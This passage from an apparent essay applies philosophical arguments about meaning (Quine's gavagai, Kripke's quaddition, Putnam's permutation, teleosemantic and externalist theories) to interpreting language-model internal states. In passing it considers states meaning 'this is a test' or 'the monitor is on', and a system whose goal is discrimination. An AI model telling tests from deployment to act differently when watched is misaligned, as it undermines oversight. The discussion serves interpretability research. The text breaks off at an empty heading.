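Eric Drexler, a technology researcher, has proposed avoiding some of this translation by building AI systems whose knowledge has a language-like structure from the start. His format, quasilinguistic neural representations, uses vectors in place of words and a graph of labelled links between the vectors in place of grammar. The system would learn these representations in training and keep them in an external store, where it and other systems could look up, compare and revise them.

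The vectors could express more than words can. About a hundred numbers can specify a face in more detail than a page of prose. The links would record how the parts relate, such as who bit whom, which a plain list of active concepts leaves out. If each fact had its own entry, people could find a mistaken entry and correct it.

Drexler accepts that people might not be able to read everything in the store. Some entries might correspond closely to English sentences, and people could translate them with some loss. Others might be easier to explain with a diagram or a demonstration. In the worst case he considers plausible, people could identify an entry's topic, such as stars rather than molecules, but not understand its content. The graph would make the structure of a thought explicit, which would help people locate an alien concept. It wouldn't help them understand the concept, because they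 would still have to interpret each vector. A model could also absorb the content it used most often into its weights, and the store would then no longer show what the model was relying on.

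## Do internal states have one determinate meaning?

People who interpret a vector usually assume it has a meaning to find. Between 1960 and 1982, the philosophers W. V. O. Quine, Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke published arguments that cast doubt on the same assumption about human words. Their arguments apply to neural networks with little change.

### Missing evidence and missing facts

A meaning is underdetermined if the evidence fits more than one candidate. It is indeterminate if there is no fact about which candidate is right, so no evidence could settle the question. The internal state that might mean either "this is a test" or "this text is artificial" is so far only underdetermined, because further experiments might rule one out. It would be indeterminate if both readings fit the results of every possible experiment and every other fact.

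Quine held that there is a fact of the matter in physics but none in translation, even though two different theories of molecules might both fit everything that people can observe about ordinary objects. According to *The Asymmetry Between Quine's Indeterminacy of Translation Thesis and Underdetermination of Theory* (2003), he used "fact of the matter" to mean a physical fact. On that reading, rival theories of molecules disagree about the physical world, whereas two translations can agree about every physical fact, including those about the speaker's nerves, and still disagree about what the speaker said.

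A linguist choosing between two translations can always hope that new evidence will decide between them. Interpreters of a neural network have less reason to hope for this, because the people who run the network can save every weight and activation. They may still learn more about its training and environment, but if those facts also leave the meaning open, more measurement will not help.

### Quine's rabbit

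Quine imagined a linguist who arrives among speakers of an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a man says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit" as a guess. She tests it by asking "Gavagai?" in different situations and noting whether he agrees. (She first has to work out which of his words means "yes". Quine suggests repeating the man's own remarks back to him and listening for what he says next.)

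Suppose the speaker agrees to "Gavagai?" whenever a rabbit is in view and at no other time. "There's a rabbit" is then a well-supported translation of the whole sentence. But the word "gavagai" might apply to rabbits, to undetached rabbit parts (such as an ear still on the rabbit) or to rabbit stages (brief slices of a rabbit's life). Whenever one of these is present, so are the others, so he would agree in the same situations whichever the word applied to. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a part and a stage of it.

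The linguist might point to a rabbit, wait a minute, point again and ask the speaker whether this is the same gavagai. If he says yes, that seems to rule out "gavagai" referring to a stage of a rabbit, since the rabbit is now at a different stage. But to ask the question, she had to translate some phrase of his language as "is the same as", and she could have translated that phrase differently.

| Translation of "gavagai" | Translation of the linking phrase | What the man agreed to |
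|---|---|---|
| rabbit | is the same as | This rabbit is the same as the earlier rabbit |
| rabbit stage | is a stage of the same animal as | This rabbit stage is a stage of the same animal as the earlier one |

Both translations of the speaker's answer are true. Quine thought a translator could always offset a change in one word with changes elsewhere, so that rival translation manuals would fit everything the speakers were disposed to say. Linguists would choose "rabbit" because they expect people to have short words for whole, conspicuous things. Quine accepted this as a working rule, but not as a fact about the speaker.

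The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* distinguishes two claims. The first is that the reference of individual words is indeterminate while the overall meaning of the sentence stays the same, as in Quine's rabbit example. Quine thought he had a trivial proof of this. The second is that two equally good translation manuals could give a whole sentence different overall meanings. He had no proof of this and came to call it a conjecture.

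The conjecture is the greater concern for AI safety. It makes no difference to developers if a model's "rabbit" feature could equally well stand for undetached rabbit parts, but they would have a serious problem if "the monitor is on" and "the monitor is off" were both correct translations of the same state. Nobody has produced such an example in a natural language, and it is hard to see how one would work, because a translation has to preserve how sentences relate to each other and to what speakers observe. Anyone who swapped "on" and "off" would also have to reinterpret the states that lead the model to expect a recording, then the states that register whether a recording exists, and so on until the changes reached something an observer could check.

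Quine's rabbit example is also disputed. One objection to the rival translations relies on how words combine. Suppose the man refuses to apply "white gavagai" to a brown rabbit with a white tail. The tail is a white undetached rabbit part, so if "gavagai" meant "undetached rabbit part", he should have accepted the phrase. A defender of Quine can answer that the man's word for "white" means "part of a white animal", but then has to explain why he also uses it for snow. Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, credits Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor with proposed counterexamples to Quine and notes that other philosophers have suggested patches. Each patch makes the rival translation more complicated. That is a good reason not to use the translation, but it is a reason to call it false only if simplicity is evidence about meaning.

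### Adding or quadding?

Kripke's argument appeared in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, and he presented it as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke". It uses an invented function called quaddition:

*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* ⊕ *y* = 5, otherwise

In *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, Verheggen describes a case in which you have so far added only numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic says you should have answered 5, because by "plus" you have always meant quaddition. All your past answers fit his claim, since quaddition gives the same results as addition for numbers smaller than 57.

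According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the skeptic accepts that 125 is the sum and lets you cite any fact about yourself, mental or physical. He doesn't question your memory, but the fact you cite must make it the case that you meant addition, and it must also show why you *ought* to answer 125, not just that you will. If no fact does both, then it isn't true that you mean addition rather than quaddition, according to the version of the argument that Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* sets out as numbered premises.

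The same puzzle arises for a small network. Suppose it gives the right sum for all 57 × 57 = 3,249 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56, but outputs 5 when someone enters 60 and 70. It could be making a mistake in addition or computing quaddition correctly.

The network's record on the 3,249 pairs fits both addition and quaddition. Its weights are more informative, since anyone who worked through them could have predicted the 5. A researcher might find a component that checks whether either number is above 56 and, if so, replaces the sum with 5. But nothing in the weights marks an output as an error, and the component is a fault if the network is adding but essential if it is quadding. *Kripke contra computationalism* (Feser, 2012) explains that Kripke made this point about ordinary computers. What counts as a malfunction depends on which program a machine is running, so we cannot dismiss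 the 5 as a malfunction before we know whether the network is adding or quadding.

Many philosophers have tried to answer the sceptic with dispositions, which are facts about what someone would do if asked. On this view, you mean addition if you would give the sum of any two numbers. The reply looks even better for a network than for a person, because we can work out from the weights what it would do. Kripke's sceptic has three objections:

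- **Finitude.** Nobody lives long enough to add numbers with a billion billion digits, so your dispositions also fit a function that departs from addition only beyond your reach. A physical network has limits too. We could say that it would add larger numbers if it had more capacity, but that depends on how someone enlarged it, and we cannot require the enlargement to preserve addition without assuming the answer.
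- **Systematic error.** Suppose a child answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6, and so on. We would like to say that she is adding badly. If her dispositions fix what she means, she is correctly computing something else. By the same reasoning, the network is quadding rightly, and no network could be systematically wrong about anything.
- **Normativity.** Dispositions are facts about what you will answer, and the sceptic asked what you should answer. Kripke thought that almost all objections to the dispositional view come down to this one.

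Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that no fact about a speaker considered alone determines what she means. He suggests that other people are still entitled to say she means addition if her answers agree with theirs often enough. Simon Blackburn objected that a community's dispositions are also finite, so its members could all be computing the same deviant function. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker thought the argument refuted itself, since nobody could state it if no word meant anything.

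Other critics reject the assumption behind the sceptic's argument. John McDowell argued that the sceptic treats understanding a rule as interpreting it, and any interpretation needs another to fix how to apply it. If you explain that you add by counting marbles, the sceptic will ask what you meant by "count". McDowell's answer, which he finds in Wittgenstein, is that people learn to follow rules through training in a shared custom, without an interpretation in between. Crispin Wright thought that meaning could be a basic fact that need not be reduced to any other. There is nothing mysterious about a landowner who intends to prosecute all trespassers, even though his intention covers endless cases he has not thought of individually.

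These claims are reasonable when applied to people, but they don't help much in interpreting a network. An interpreter cannot look up an irreducible fact of meaning in a table of weights. Shared customs may help with the words a model prints, because those are public English, but there are no customs for using its internal values, such as the 212th number in its fortieth layer.

A network could in principle have its own standard of error. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, distinguishes a failure that a system's own organisation recognises from a mismatch that only an observer sees. If the network had a component that recalculated each answer by another method and raised an alarm at the 5, that would be some reason to call the 5 a mistake by the network's own standard. Kripke's sceptic would still ask why the alarm means "wrong" and not "number above 56".

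The developers can repair the network before this question is answered. They wanted 130, so for their purposes 5 is wrong. The repair depends on the mechanism, which they can determine from the weights. If a component overrides the sum, they can remove that component. If the network never learned to handle larger numbers, they can train it on more examples.

The same puzzle affects concepts. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a state represent cats rather than cat-shaped things. If the state becomes active when the network sees a cat-shaped cushion, it may mean "cat-shaped thing" and be right, or mean "cat" and be wrong. We can observe the activation, but we still need a standard for what counts as an error to determine what the state means.

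### Putnam's permutation

Quine reinterpreted one word and Kripke reinterpreted a rule, while Putnam showed how to change what every word refers to at once. In *Realism and Reason* (1977), Putnam described speakers as building a symbolic representation of their environment. His argument raises the question of what ties the symbols to one set of things in that environment rather than another.

Suppose a world contains only a cat called Felix, which purrs, and a cherry called Ruby, which does not. We can reinterpret the language by swapping the two objects everywhere.

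| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Felix" | the cat | the cherry |
| "Ruby" | the cherry | the cat |
| "purrs" | applies to the cat | applies to the cherry |
| "Felix purrs" | true | true |
| "Ruby purrs" | false | false |

"Felix" now refers to the cherry and "purrs" now applies to it, so the sentence stays true. "Something purrs" and "not everything purrs" also stay true, because "purrs" still applies to exactly one of the two things. The method works for any number of objects. If π is the swap, an object *a* belongs to a class *P* exactly when π(*a*) belongs to the swapped class π(*P*). Putnam also let the reinterpretation vary between possible situations, so that "cat" refers to cherries in some of them, but "A cat is on a mat" is true in exactly the same situations as before. Knowing all the conditions under which every sentence is true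 would therefore not be enough to deduce what the words refer to.

According to PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument*, Putnam meant the result as a reductio of metaphysical realism. This is roughly the view that the world consists of objects that do not depend on how we think about them, and that our statements are true by corresponding to those objects. Putnam did not believe that "cat" might refer to cherries, and he argued that if metaphysical realism implies that reference is this indeterminate, it is wrong.

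### Swapping the numbers in a network

A similar swap is possible inside a network. Suppose an activation is (1, 0) and the next layer multiplies it by the weights (2, 3) and adds up the results:

1 × 2 + 0 × 3 = 2

Exchange the two positions in the activation and in the weights, and the output is the same:

0 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 2

If the previous layer also outputs its numbers in the new order, the whole network gives the same output for every input. A layer with ten positions can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders without changing the network's output, so no position has a meaning by itself. If "the first number stands for apples" is true of the original network, it is false of the rearranged one, although the two behave identically.

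This is less alarming than it sounds, because the number that stood for apples still exists after the swap. It comes from the same inputs and has the same effect on the output, so a researcher who labels it by that role can find it again. Quine made a similar point about scientific theories. If we spell one term differently wherever it occurs, we get a different set of sentences, but only the spelling has changed. Rearranging a network likewise changes its vehicles, but we can still assign the same contents to them.

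Putnam's swap changes the contents but not the vehicles, and the example can illustrate it too. Suppose the network calculates a bill. One interpreter says that the first number counts apples, at 2 euros each, and the second counts pears, at 3 euros each. The activation then means "one apple, no pears", and the output is a bill for 2 euros. Another interpreter swaps the fruits, so that the first number counts pears at 2 euros and the second counts apples at 3. The activation now means "one pear, no apples", and the bill is still 2 euros. Both interpretations fit every number in the network. This time, labelling the numbers by their role in the calculation would not decide between the interpretations, because the two interpreters agree about that role.

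The example leaves out the scanner at the till. If the first number rises whenever someone puts an apple in front of the scanner, most people would say that the number is a count of apples.

### Causes and natural kinds

The scanner illustrates the causal reply to Putnam, which is that "cat" refers to cats because our use of the word is connected in the right way to cats and not to cherries. Putnam answered that this only adds another sentence to our theory, and that we can reinterpret "cause" along with every other word. The usual response is that causal connections don't depend on how we describe them. The scanner is connected to the first number whether or not anyone has a theory about it, and reinterpreting the word "connected" would not make it respond to pears.

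Causal links don't rule out every rival interpretation, however. A rabbit's undetached parts and its present stage cause whatever the rabbit causes. David Lewis proposed a different constraint in *Putnam's Paradox*. He held that most classes of things are miscellaneous, but some are more natural because their members really resemble one another. On his view, a good interpretation has to fit how speakers use their words, and among those that fit, the one that assigns more natural meanings is correct. The class of cats, for example, is more natural than a class that contains cats in some situations and cherries in others.

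For Lewis, this is a fact about the world, and nobody has to know it or intend it. Naturalness would therefore make one translation true as well as convenient, which Quine thought simplicity could not do. But accepting this requires believing in objective naturalness. People who think that classes are natural only relative to someone's interests will see his account as a description of our habits as interpreters.

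The same constraint gives a plausible answer to the question about the adding network, though the answer is a matter of degree. Suppose the network can handle any two numbers from 0 to 99, which makes 10,000 pairs. If it outputs 5 instead of the sum for just one pair, "addition, with one mistake" is a much more natural description than "a function like addition except for that pair", and addition still matches every other output. If it outputs 5 for all 6,751 pairs that include a number above 56, addition fails to match more than two-thirds of its outputs, so it is more accurate to say that the network computes something else. There may be no exact point at which one description becomes better than the other, just as there is no exact number of hairs below which a man is bald.

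An interpreter who relies on Lewis's constraint should not confuse natural categories with familiar ones. In Cappelen and Dever's example, an AI system groups together patients, birds and a high-pressure area. The grouping looks arbitrary, but if they all share a single cause, the category could be as natural as any disease we have a name for. "This is a test" seems a more natural meaning than "this text has the layout of a benchmark", but if a state responds to the layout when there is no test, naturalness is no reason to ignore that evidence. The constraint is for choosing among interpretations that fit the evidence about equally well, and an interpreter can only know that they do after trying to tell them apart.

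### Do the arguments prove too much?

These arguments apply to people as well as machines. Neurons have no labels either, people have added only finitely many numbers, and Quine applied his thesis to translating English into English. If the arguments show that a network's states have no determinate meaning, they seem to show the same about our own thoughts. Many readers conclude that the arguments must contain a mistake, even if they cannot find it.

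That is a good reason to resist the conclusion about people, but it applies to networks only if they also have whatever makes human meaning determinate. We start out sure that people mean things by their words, but we can't justifiably start out equally sure about the middle layers of a language model. Feser also sees a difference between people and machines. He argues that, whatever we say about what people mean by "plus", no physical features of a computer determine that it is adding rather than quadding. His target is the theory that the mind is a kind of computation. Someone who thinks the human brain is a physical system whose physical features and surroundings are enough for it to mean something has to reject this argument for both brains and computers, or for neither.

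Quine would have seen less of a problem, because he thought communication could succeed despite indeterminacy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he counted communication as successful when conversation goes smoothly and people can often predict one another's reactions. Translators do succeed, though they may have been able to do so in more than one way. The same standard would suit much of interpretability, where researchers mostly want to know what a model will do and how to change it.

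### When does indeterminacy matter?

How much this matters in practice depends on whether the rival interpretations make different predictions. If they agree about every output, every intervention and every situation the system could meet, a developer can choose whichever is easiest to use. For example, interpreting a state as "rabbit" or as "undetached rabbit parts" makes no difference to the safety of rabbits, because a system that reliably avoids harming one also avoids harming the other.

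Even here, researchers must avoid mixing manuals. Suppose one team decides, without looking at the scanner, that the first number in the billing network counts apples. Another team, working on the weights, has adopted the rival scheme, in which apples cost 3 euros. Each scheme is consistent, but anyone who combines the first team's reading of the activation with the second team's prices will predict a bill of 3 euros when the network outputs 2. Researchers who combine labels from several interpretability tools could make the same mistake and would be much less likely to notice it.

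Some rival interpretations of a system's internal states make all the same predictions but differ on whether the system made an error. That difference may affect whom we blame, or whether we call a false answer a lie. The problem is more serious for beliefs and goals, because an interpreter can often offset a change in the beliefs they attribute to the system with a change in the goals, or the reverse.

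Indeterminacy also comes in degrees, as Nick Bostrom argues in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*. He thinks the degree is probably not very high. If all acceptable translations of a model's states agreed on 990 sentences out of 1,000, a developer could rely on those 990 and treat the other 10 as open. A log of the model's states would still be complete with gaps for those 10, because there would be no fact to record.

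Rival interpretations are dangerous when they agree on every case anyone has examined but differ on one that nobody has. Addition and quaddition are rivals of this kind if the network has only been given numbers below 57. One trial with 60 and 70 would separate them, so calling the choice indeterminate would be a mistake, and possibly a serious one. Usually nobody knows which inputs to test. Numbers from 0 to 999 form a million pairs, and a thousand random trials would have a 99.9 per cent chance of missing a single pair on which the network departed from addition. A researcher who found the component in the weights that causes the departure would not have to find that pair by chance, and could describe what the component does without deciding whether the network was adding.

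## What could fix the meaning of an internal state?

Philosophers have several theories of what would make one interpretation of a network's internal states correct rather than another. Suppose a direction in one of a language model's middle layers is active when the model reads text about Paris. This internal state might mean the city, the word "Paris", something about France, or nothing at all. A theory of content should determine which of these is right. It should also explain how the state could be wrong, because the capacity for error separates a representation from a mere effect, as Millière and Buckner point out.

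### What the state correlates with

Informational theories start from natural signs, such as smoke, which carries information about fire. On the simplest version, a state means whatever it reliably correlates with. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures the correlation as mutual information:

I(state, topic) = H(state) − H(state | topic)

H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits, and the second term is the uncertainty about the state that remains once we know the topic. For example, in a set of 100 passages, 40 might be about the French capital, 10 about Paris, Texas, and 50 about neither. If the state is active only for the 50 passages about either Paris, its entropy is 1 bit. Once we learn whether a passage is about the French capital, 0.39 bits of uncertainty remain, so the state carries 0.61 bits of information about that. If we instead learn whether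 the passage is about either Paris, no uncertainty remains, so the state carries 1 bit of information about "the French capital or Paris, Texas".

This is the disjunction problem. The state seems to be wrong when the town in Texas activates it, but on this theory it correctly represents a topic that includes both places. Millière and Buckner give the standard example of a frog whose neural state responds to flies and occasionally to bees, and so would mean "fly or bee". Choosing the content that correlates most strongly with the state makes things worse, because this is always a description of everything that activates the state, and a state with that content can never be wrong. In Fred Dretske's influential informational theory, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains. Information in this sense can't be false,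 so Dretske distinguished carrying information from representing, and tried to explain how a state acquires the function of indicating something during a period of learning.

Mutual information is also symmetric. The topic of a passage carries exactly as much information about a language model's internal state as the state carries about the topic, so mutual information can't by itself explain why the state would represent the topic and not the other way around.

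For a model trained only on text, there is a further rival, because the state correlates more closely with words than with the city. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller dramatised this with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded English speakers. It learns the statistical patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them, but it has never met a coconut and, they argue, cannot know what "coconut" means. One could reply that the word correlates with coconuts, so the octopus has an indirect link to them. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, doubts that this link is strong enough, because people constantly write about things that are absent, past or fictional. (Many current models also process images, which gives them a less roundabout link to Paris.)

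### What training selected it for

Teleosemantic theories explain error by giving states a function. A state means whatever selection gave it the function of tracking. Frogs snap at small dark things that fly past, and the habit lasted because enough of those things were flies. The frog's state therefore means "fly", and it is wrong when a bee sets it off. (The state could also mean "food", since the habit lasted partly because flies are food.) By the same reasoning, if the Paris state survived training because it helped with text about the French capital, its response to the town in Texas is an error.

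The version of the theory that Williams adopts, from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, requires only that a disposition's past results help explain why the system still has it. Shea counts both natural selection and learning from feedback as ways this can happen. Although no rival networks compete to survive in gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, it seems to qualify because it strengthens connections that would have reduced the error and weakens those that would have increased it. But some states may persist as by-products of useful ones, so an interpreter cannot assume that every state has a function.

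The harder question is what the training selected for. In pretraining, the stage of next-token prediction, the loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose 70 per cent of the training sentences about Marie Curie's birthplace name Paris and 30 per cent name Warsaw, which is correct. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of *p* and "Warsaw" the rest, its average loss is

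−0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*)

The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when *p* is 0.7. A model that gave the truth a probability of 0.99 would have a loss of 3.23, and training would push it back towards the popular mistake. Williams similarly argues that if Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed, "Warsaw" would become the wrong answer to a question about the capital but remain the best prediction of what people write.

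That suggests that pretraining gives a model the task of tracking text, but some states inside the model may still have functions that concern more than text. Williams imagines a model that has to continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography. It might start from the real facts and then adjust its answer away from them. A state that tracked where Paris really is could help such a model predict a false sentence.

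Developers usually train a model further on people's judgements of its answers. Williams argues that if raters reject "Paris" as Curie's birthplace because it is false, then truth has helped to shape what the model does, and its states can acquire the function of tracking facts about the world. But raters reward what they believe to be true, so a rater who thought Curie was born in Paris would reinforce that mistake. The frog's case is different, because a frog that swallows pebbles will starve regardless of what anyone believes. Where raters can't check an answer, the training history fits "what raters accept about Paris" at least as well as "what is true of Paris", and these are also the cases where developers would most like to know which of the two a state represents.

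### How the state relates to other states

A map of France represents Paris partly by where it puts the dot for Paris relative to the other dots. Structural theories apply this idea to internal states, pairing them with things in the world so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. The best-known biological example is place cells in a rat's brain, each of which is most active when the rat is in one location. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together, and several models of how rats plan a route rely on this correspondence.

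A correspondence between a model's activations and something in the world cannot by itself determine what the activations represent, because such correspondences are too easy to find. Suppose the activations for Paris, Berlin and Warsaw lie at 0.2, 1.3 and 2.1 along some direction. Their spacing matches the cities' longitudes, which are about 2, 13 and 21 degrees east, but it would match the weights of three parcels of 2, 13 and 21 kilos just as well. Williams gives the example of a frog whose brain activity happens to mirror the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, which would explain nothing about the frog.

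He therefore requires the system to exploit the correspondence. Later processing must respond to the relations between the states, and the system's success at its task must depend on how well those relations match the ones in the world.

Some evidence suggests that models respond to such relations. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick extracted the vector that a language model added when it went from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and inserted it while the model was processing other countries. The vector tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", although in 37 per cent of cases it had no effect. If models get from "France" to "Paris" in the same way, the position of the Paris state relative to the France state affects what the model computes.

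Showing that success depends on a match with the *world* is harder. Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from a model's activations, then moved the activations away from the correct coordinates. The model became much worse at naming the city's country. Moving the activations closer to the correct coordinates helped only slightly. Williams objects that the models had only been pretrained, so on his account the right measure of success was the probability of an answer in human text, not its truth. He also objects that the researchers tested only one correspondence. The activations might instead mirror patterns in how people use place names, which themselves mirror geography. Williams proposes adjusting the activations towards the real facts in one condition and towards the word statistics in another, to see which helps more. This can work only where the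 two differ. For example, Nigeria may appear in text more often with Lagos than with Abuja, its capital.

Yetman thinks representation should not depend on success at all. Someone who holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will get lost every time, but still has a map of Toronto. Yetman requires only that the state carry information the system can use, and that using it support reliable behaviour related to the topic, whether or not the behaviour succeeds. This condition seems better for safety work. A model trained to give wrong directions in Paris would need to keep track of where things are to avoid giving the right ones, and we would want a theory that counts this as representation. A defender of the success condition could answer that the model does succeed, because its task is to mislead people.

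### Where the training text came from

Semantic externalists hold that what a word refers to depends on causal links a speaker may know nothing about. On Saul Kripke's account, someone names a city, other people pick up the name from them, and the chain continues to people who have never been there. Some of those people wrote the web pages that developers use to train language models.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) defend externalism about AI systems, the view that we should explain their content by their external connections. In their example, a neural network called SmartCredit gives Lucie, a mortgage applicant, a credit score of 550, and she asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her all ten layers and about 150,000 connections, but has no good answer when she points to a neuron in the middle and asks what its first output,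 13,483, means. The computational details don't explain why the final number is about credit, since the same program could have learned to assess people's politics or favourite films from other training data. Cappelen and Dever also think that existing externalist theories are modelled too closely on human speakers and need to become more abstract before they can apply to machines.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, quote the resulting principle for names in order to attack it. On this principle, a system can refer to the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training. Most of what the model has read under the name "Paris" comes, through many intermediate steps, from the French city. The Paris state would therefore refer to that city even if much of the information were false, and its response to a passage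 about Paris, Texas would be a mistake. This is a neat solution to the disjunction problem, and it works even if the model has seen only text.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has one vector for the name "Muhammad", which millions of people share. They argue that either no source is dominant, or a famous boxer is the dominant source, in which case a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer. This objection is fair for the vectors a model starts with, but weaker for states in the middle layers, where context can make the activations for two people with the same name quite different.

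A more serious problem is that a causal link to Paris isn't enough to make something a representation. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare language models with photocopiers, whose copies inherit their meaning from the original. If a photocopier reproduces a page about Paris, the word on the copy refers to Paris, but nothing inside the machine needs to represent the city. Extending an externalist theory from printed words to internal states therefore also requires an account of how the system uses those states.

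### Testing whether the state can be wrong

Jacqueline Harding, a philosopher who has tried to make these theories testable, proposes three criteria. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) summarises them as information, use and misrepresentation. A pattern of activations must carry information about a property, the model must use that information, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Millière and Buckner show how a probe and an intervention could test all three for grammatical number. For the Paris state, the procedure would go roughly like this:

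1. **Information.** Researchers train a probe on passages that people have labelled as being about the French capital or not, and check that it classifies new passages correctly.
2. **Use.** They change the activation so that the probe no longer detects the French capital, leave the rest alone as far as they can, and ask which river runs through the city. If the state matters, the model should become less likely to answer "the Seine".
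3. **Misrepresentation.** They find a passage about Paris, Texas, after which the model mentions the Seine. If the probe classifies the activation as being about the French capital, they shift it the other way. If the model then stops mentioning the Seine, the mistake probably came from a state that misrepresented the topic.

The first two steps test separate claims, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) asks researchers to state which one they are making. Even an intervention can mislead researchers about what a model uses if it changes too much. Williams and colleagues report Harding's criticism of a popular method that repeatedly finds a direction that predicts a property and deletes that direction. She argues that the method cannot distinguish the proposed content from other content that tends to occur with it. Text about Paris is usually also about France, so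 deleting everything that predicts "Paris" would probably delete much of "France", and the Seine might disappear from the model's output because of that.

The test for misrepresentation also needs a standard of correctness from outside the experiment. The researchers called the Texas case an error because their labels marked whether each passage was about the French capital. If the labels had marked whether each passage was about any place called Paris, the same activation would have counted as correct, and the model's mistake about the river would have come from a later step. Millière and Buckner accept this. The experiments can show that a state carries information and affects behaviour, but a theory of content has to supply the standard of correctness, usually from the history of selection. Researchers who don't name a theory still choose one, in effect, when they label their data.

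### Meaningless words and meaningful states

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that a language model's outputs have no meaning at all. Their argument has two premises:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if its producer has the right kind of intentions.
2. Language models do not have such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention settles whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They extend the point to all language, because any set of marks could belong to countless possible languages, and the speaker's attitudes determine which one she is using. A chatbot's statement that bats can fly is like a sentence that an ant has accidentally traced in the sand. We interpret it as if a competent speaker had written it, and often learn something true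 by doing so. They call the meaning we supply "ersatz".

Externalists dispute the first premise. Jessica Pepp, for example, argues that a name can keep its reference through mechanical repetition. Others dispute the second, some because they think a system has whatever intentions best explain its behaviour. But even if both premises are true, the conclusion is only about printed words. A rat doesn't intend to communicate anything with its place cells, yet they can still represent places. In the same way, the Paris state could represent Paris even if the model's sentences meant nothing. The argument would still affect interpretability, because a natural language autoencoder's descriptions are also the output of a language model and so would have only the meaning that readers give them.

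Hattiangadi and Schoubye also claim that the model cannot store information about the objects that words refer to. Their evidence is that the model receives numbered tokens which need not correspond to meaningful words, that "bat" gets the same vector in both senses, and that nothing in a transformer marks its vectors as language instead of, say, protein sequences. This evidence concerns how text enters the model and doesn't settle what later layers do with the text. The claim also fits badly with their account of implicit belief in people, which says that a person has implicit beliefs about something if units inside her correspond to its parts and the units' properties vary systematically with those of the parts. The studies of latitude and longitude look for this kind of correspondence in language models. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the units correspond only to patterns among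 words, which is the possibility Williams wants to test.

Wu raises a doubt that does apply to internal states. A state may compress statistical patterns in text, which Wu calls statistical encoding, without standing for anything in a way that the system's own operations conform to. If the Paris state is only a statistical encoding, there is no point asking whether it means the city or the word. Wu also argues that the main theories of content assume a system that is already organised in the relevant way. Teleosemantics, for example, explains what a state means within a system that already uses its states as guides, but not how a system first comes to use them that way.

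This would be a gap in our understanding, but not evidence that the Paris state has no content. Biologists could tell that a frog was alive long before anyone had a good theory of how life began. Wu does not claim to have shown that language models lack representations, but suggests looking at cases where the statistics of text favor one answer and the content favors another, since a system with genuine representations should follow the content. The studies Wu cites from 2023 and 2024 found that models often followed the statistics. Those studies tested models that are now old, and a wrong answer does not show which internal states produced it, so experiments that change the states directly would be more informative.

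### What the weights leave out

Under some theories, an interpreter could work entirely from the network. In conceptual role semantics, a concept gets its meaning from its role in reasoning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill apply this to language models, and point out that words such as "justice" seem meaningful although there is no object to point to. The Paris state would mean Paris because of its links to other states, such as those for France and the Seine. But the same pattern of links can fit more than one subject. Hattiangadi and Schoubye note that the rules for the word "and" have the same structure as an electrical switch that is on only when both its inputs are on. Ned Block, a leading defender of the theory, included links to perception and action in a concept's role, which extend beyond the weights.

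The other theories all require facts from outside the network. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. If its members wrote the same texts as we do, a model trained on them would have the same weights as ours. Suppose "Paris" in English* names Warsaw and the meanings of the other words differ to match, as in Putnam's swap. An externalist would say our model has a state for Paris and theirs has a state for Warsaw. Because the two models are numerically identical, neither their weights nor a complete record of their activations could reveal the difference.

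If any of these theories is right, a full semantic representation would therefore have to draw on other evidence. A teleosemantic interpreter needs the training data, the loss function and the instructions given to raters. An interpreter who relies on structure needs to know the model's tasks and how the world is arranged, and an externalist needs to know where the texts came from. The developers already have much of this information, but someone who downloads a model's weights often does not, because many companies that publish weights keep the training data private.

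The missing facts usually do little harm, because the people who interpret the model speak the language it learned from and correctly assume that "Paris" means Paris. That assumption is less safe when the model's history differs from theirs. Suppose a company further trains a model on internal documents in which "Paris" is the name of a server. If the state's content depends on the dominant source of its information, it probably still refers to the city, because millions of web pages outweigh a few thousand documents. If its content depends on what training most recently selected it to track, it may now refer to the server, at least when the model is working for that company. Both answers fit the same weights and history. An engineer could test what the model does when told to shut down Paris, but she would have to choose between the theories before she could say what the state means.

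## Can an AI's beliefs and goals be read off as well as its concepts?

Suppose the engineer decides that "Paris" means the server, and then finds an internal state that represents "Paris is offline". She still doesn't know whether the system believes the server has gone down or intends to take it down, because the two attitudes have the same content.

In an example from Chalmers, a system can believe that banks often deny loans to members of some demographic group, or have that outcome as a goal. A program that audits banks for discrimination would need the belief, but a program with the goal would discriminate. A tool that only lists active concepts would print the same list for both programs.

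### What a thought log would contain

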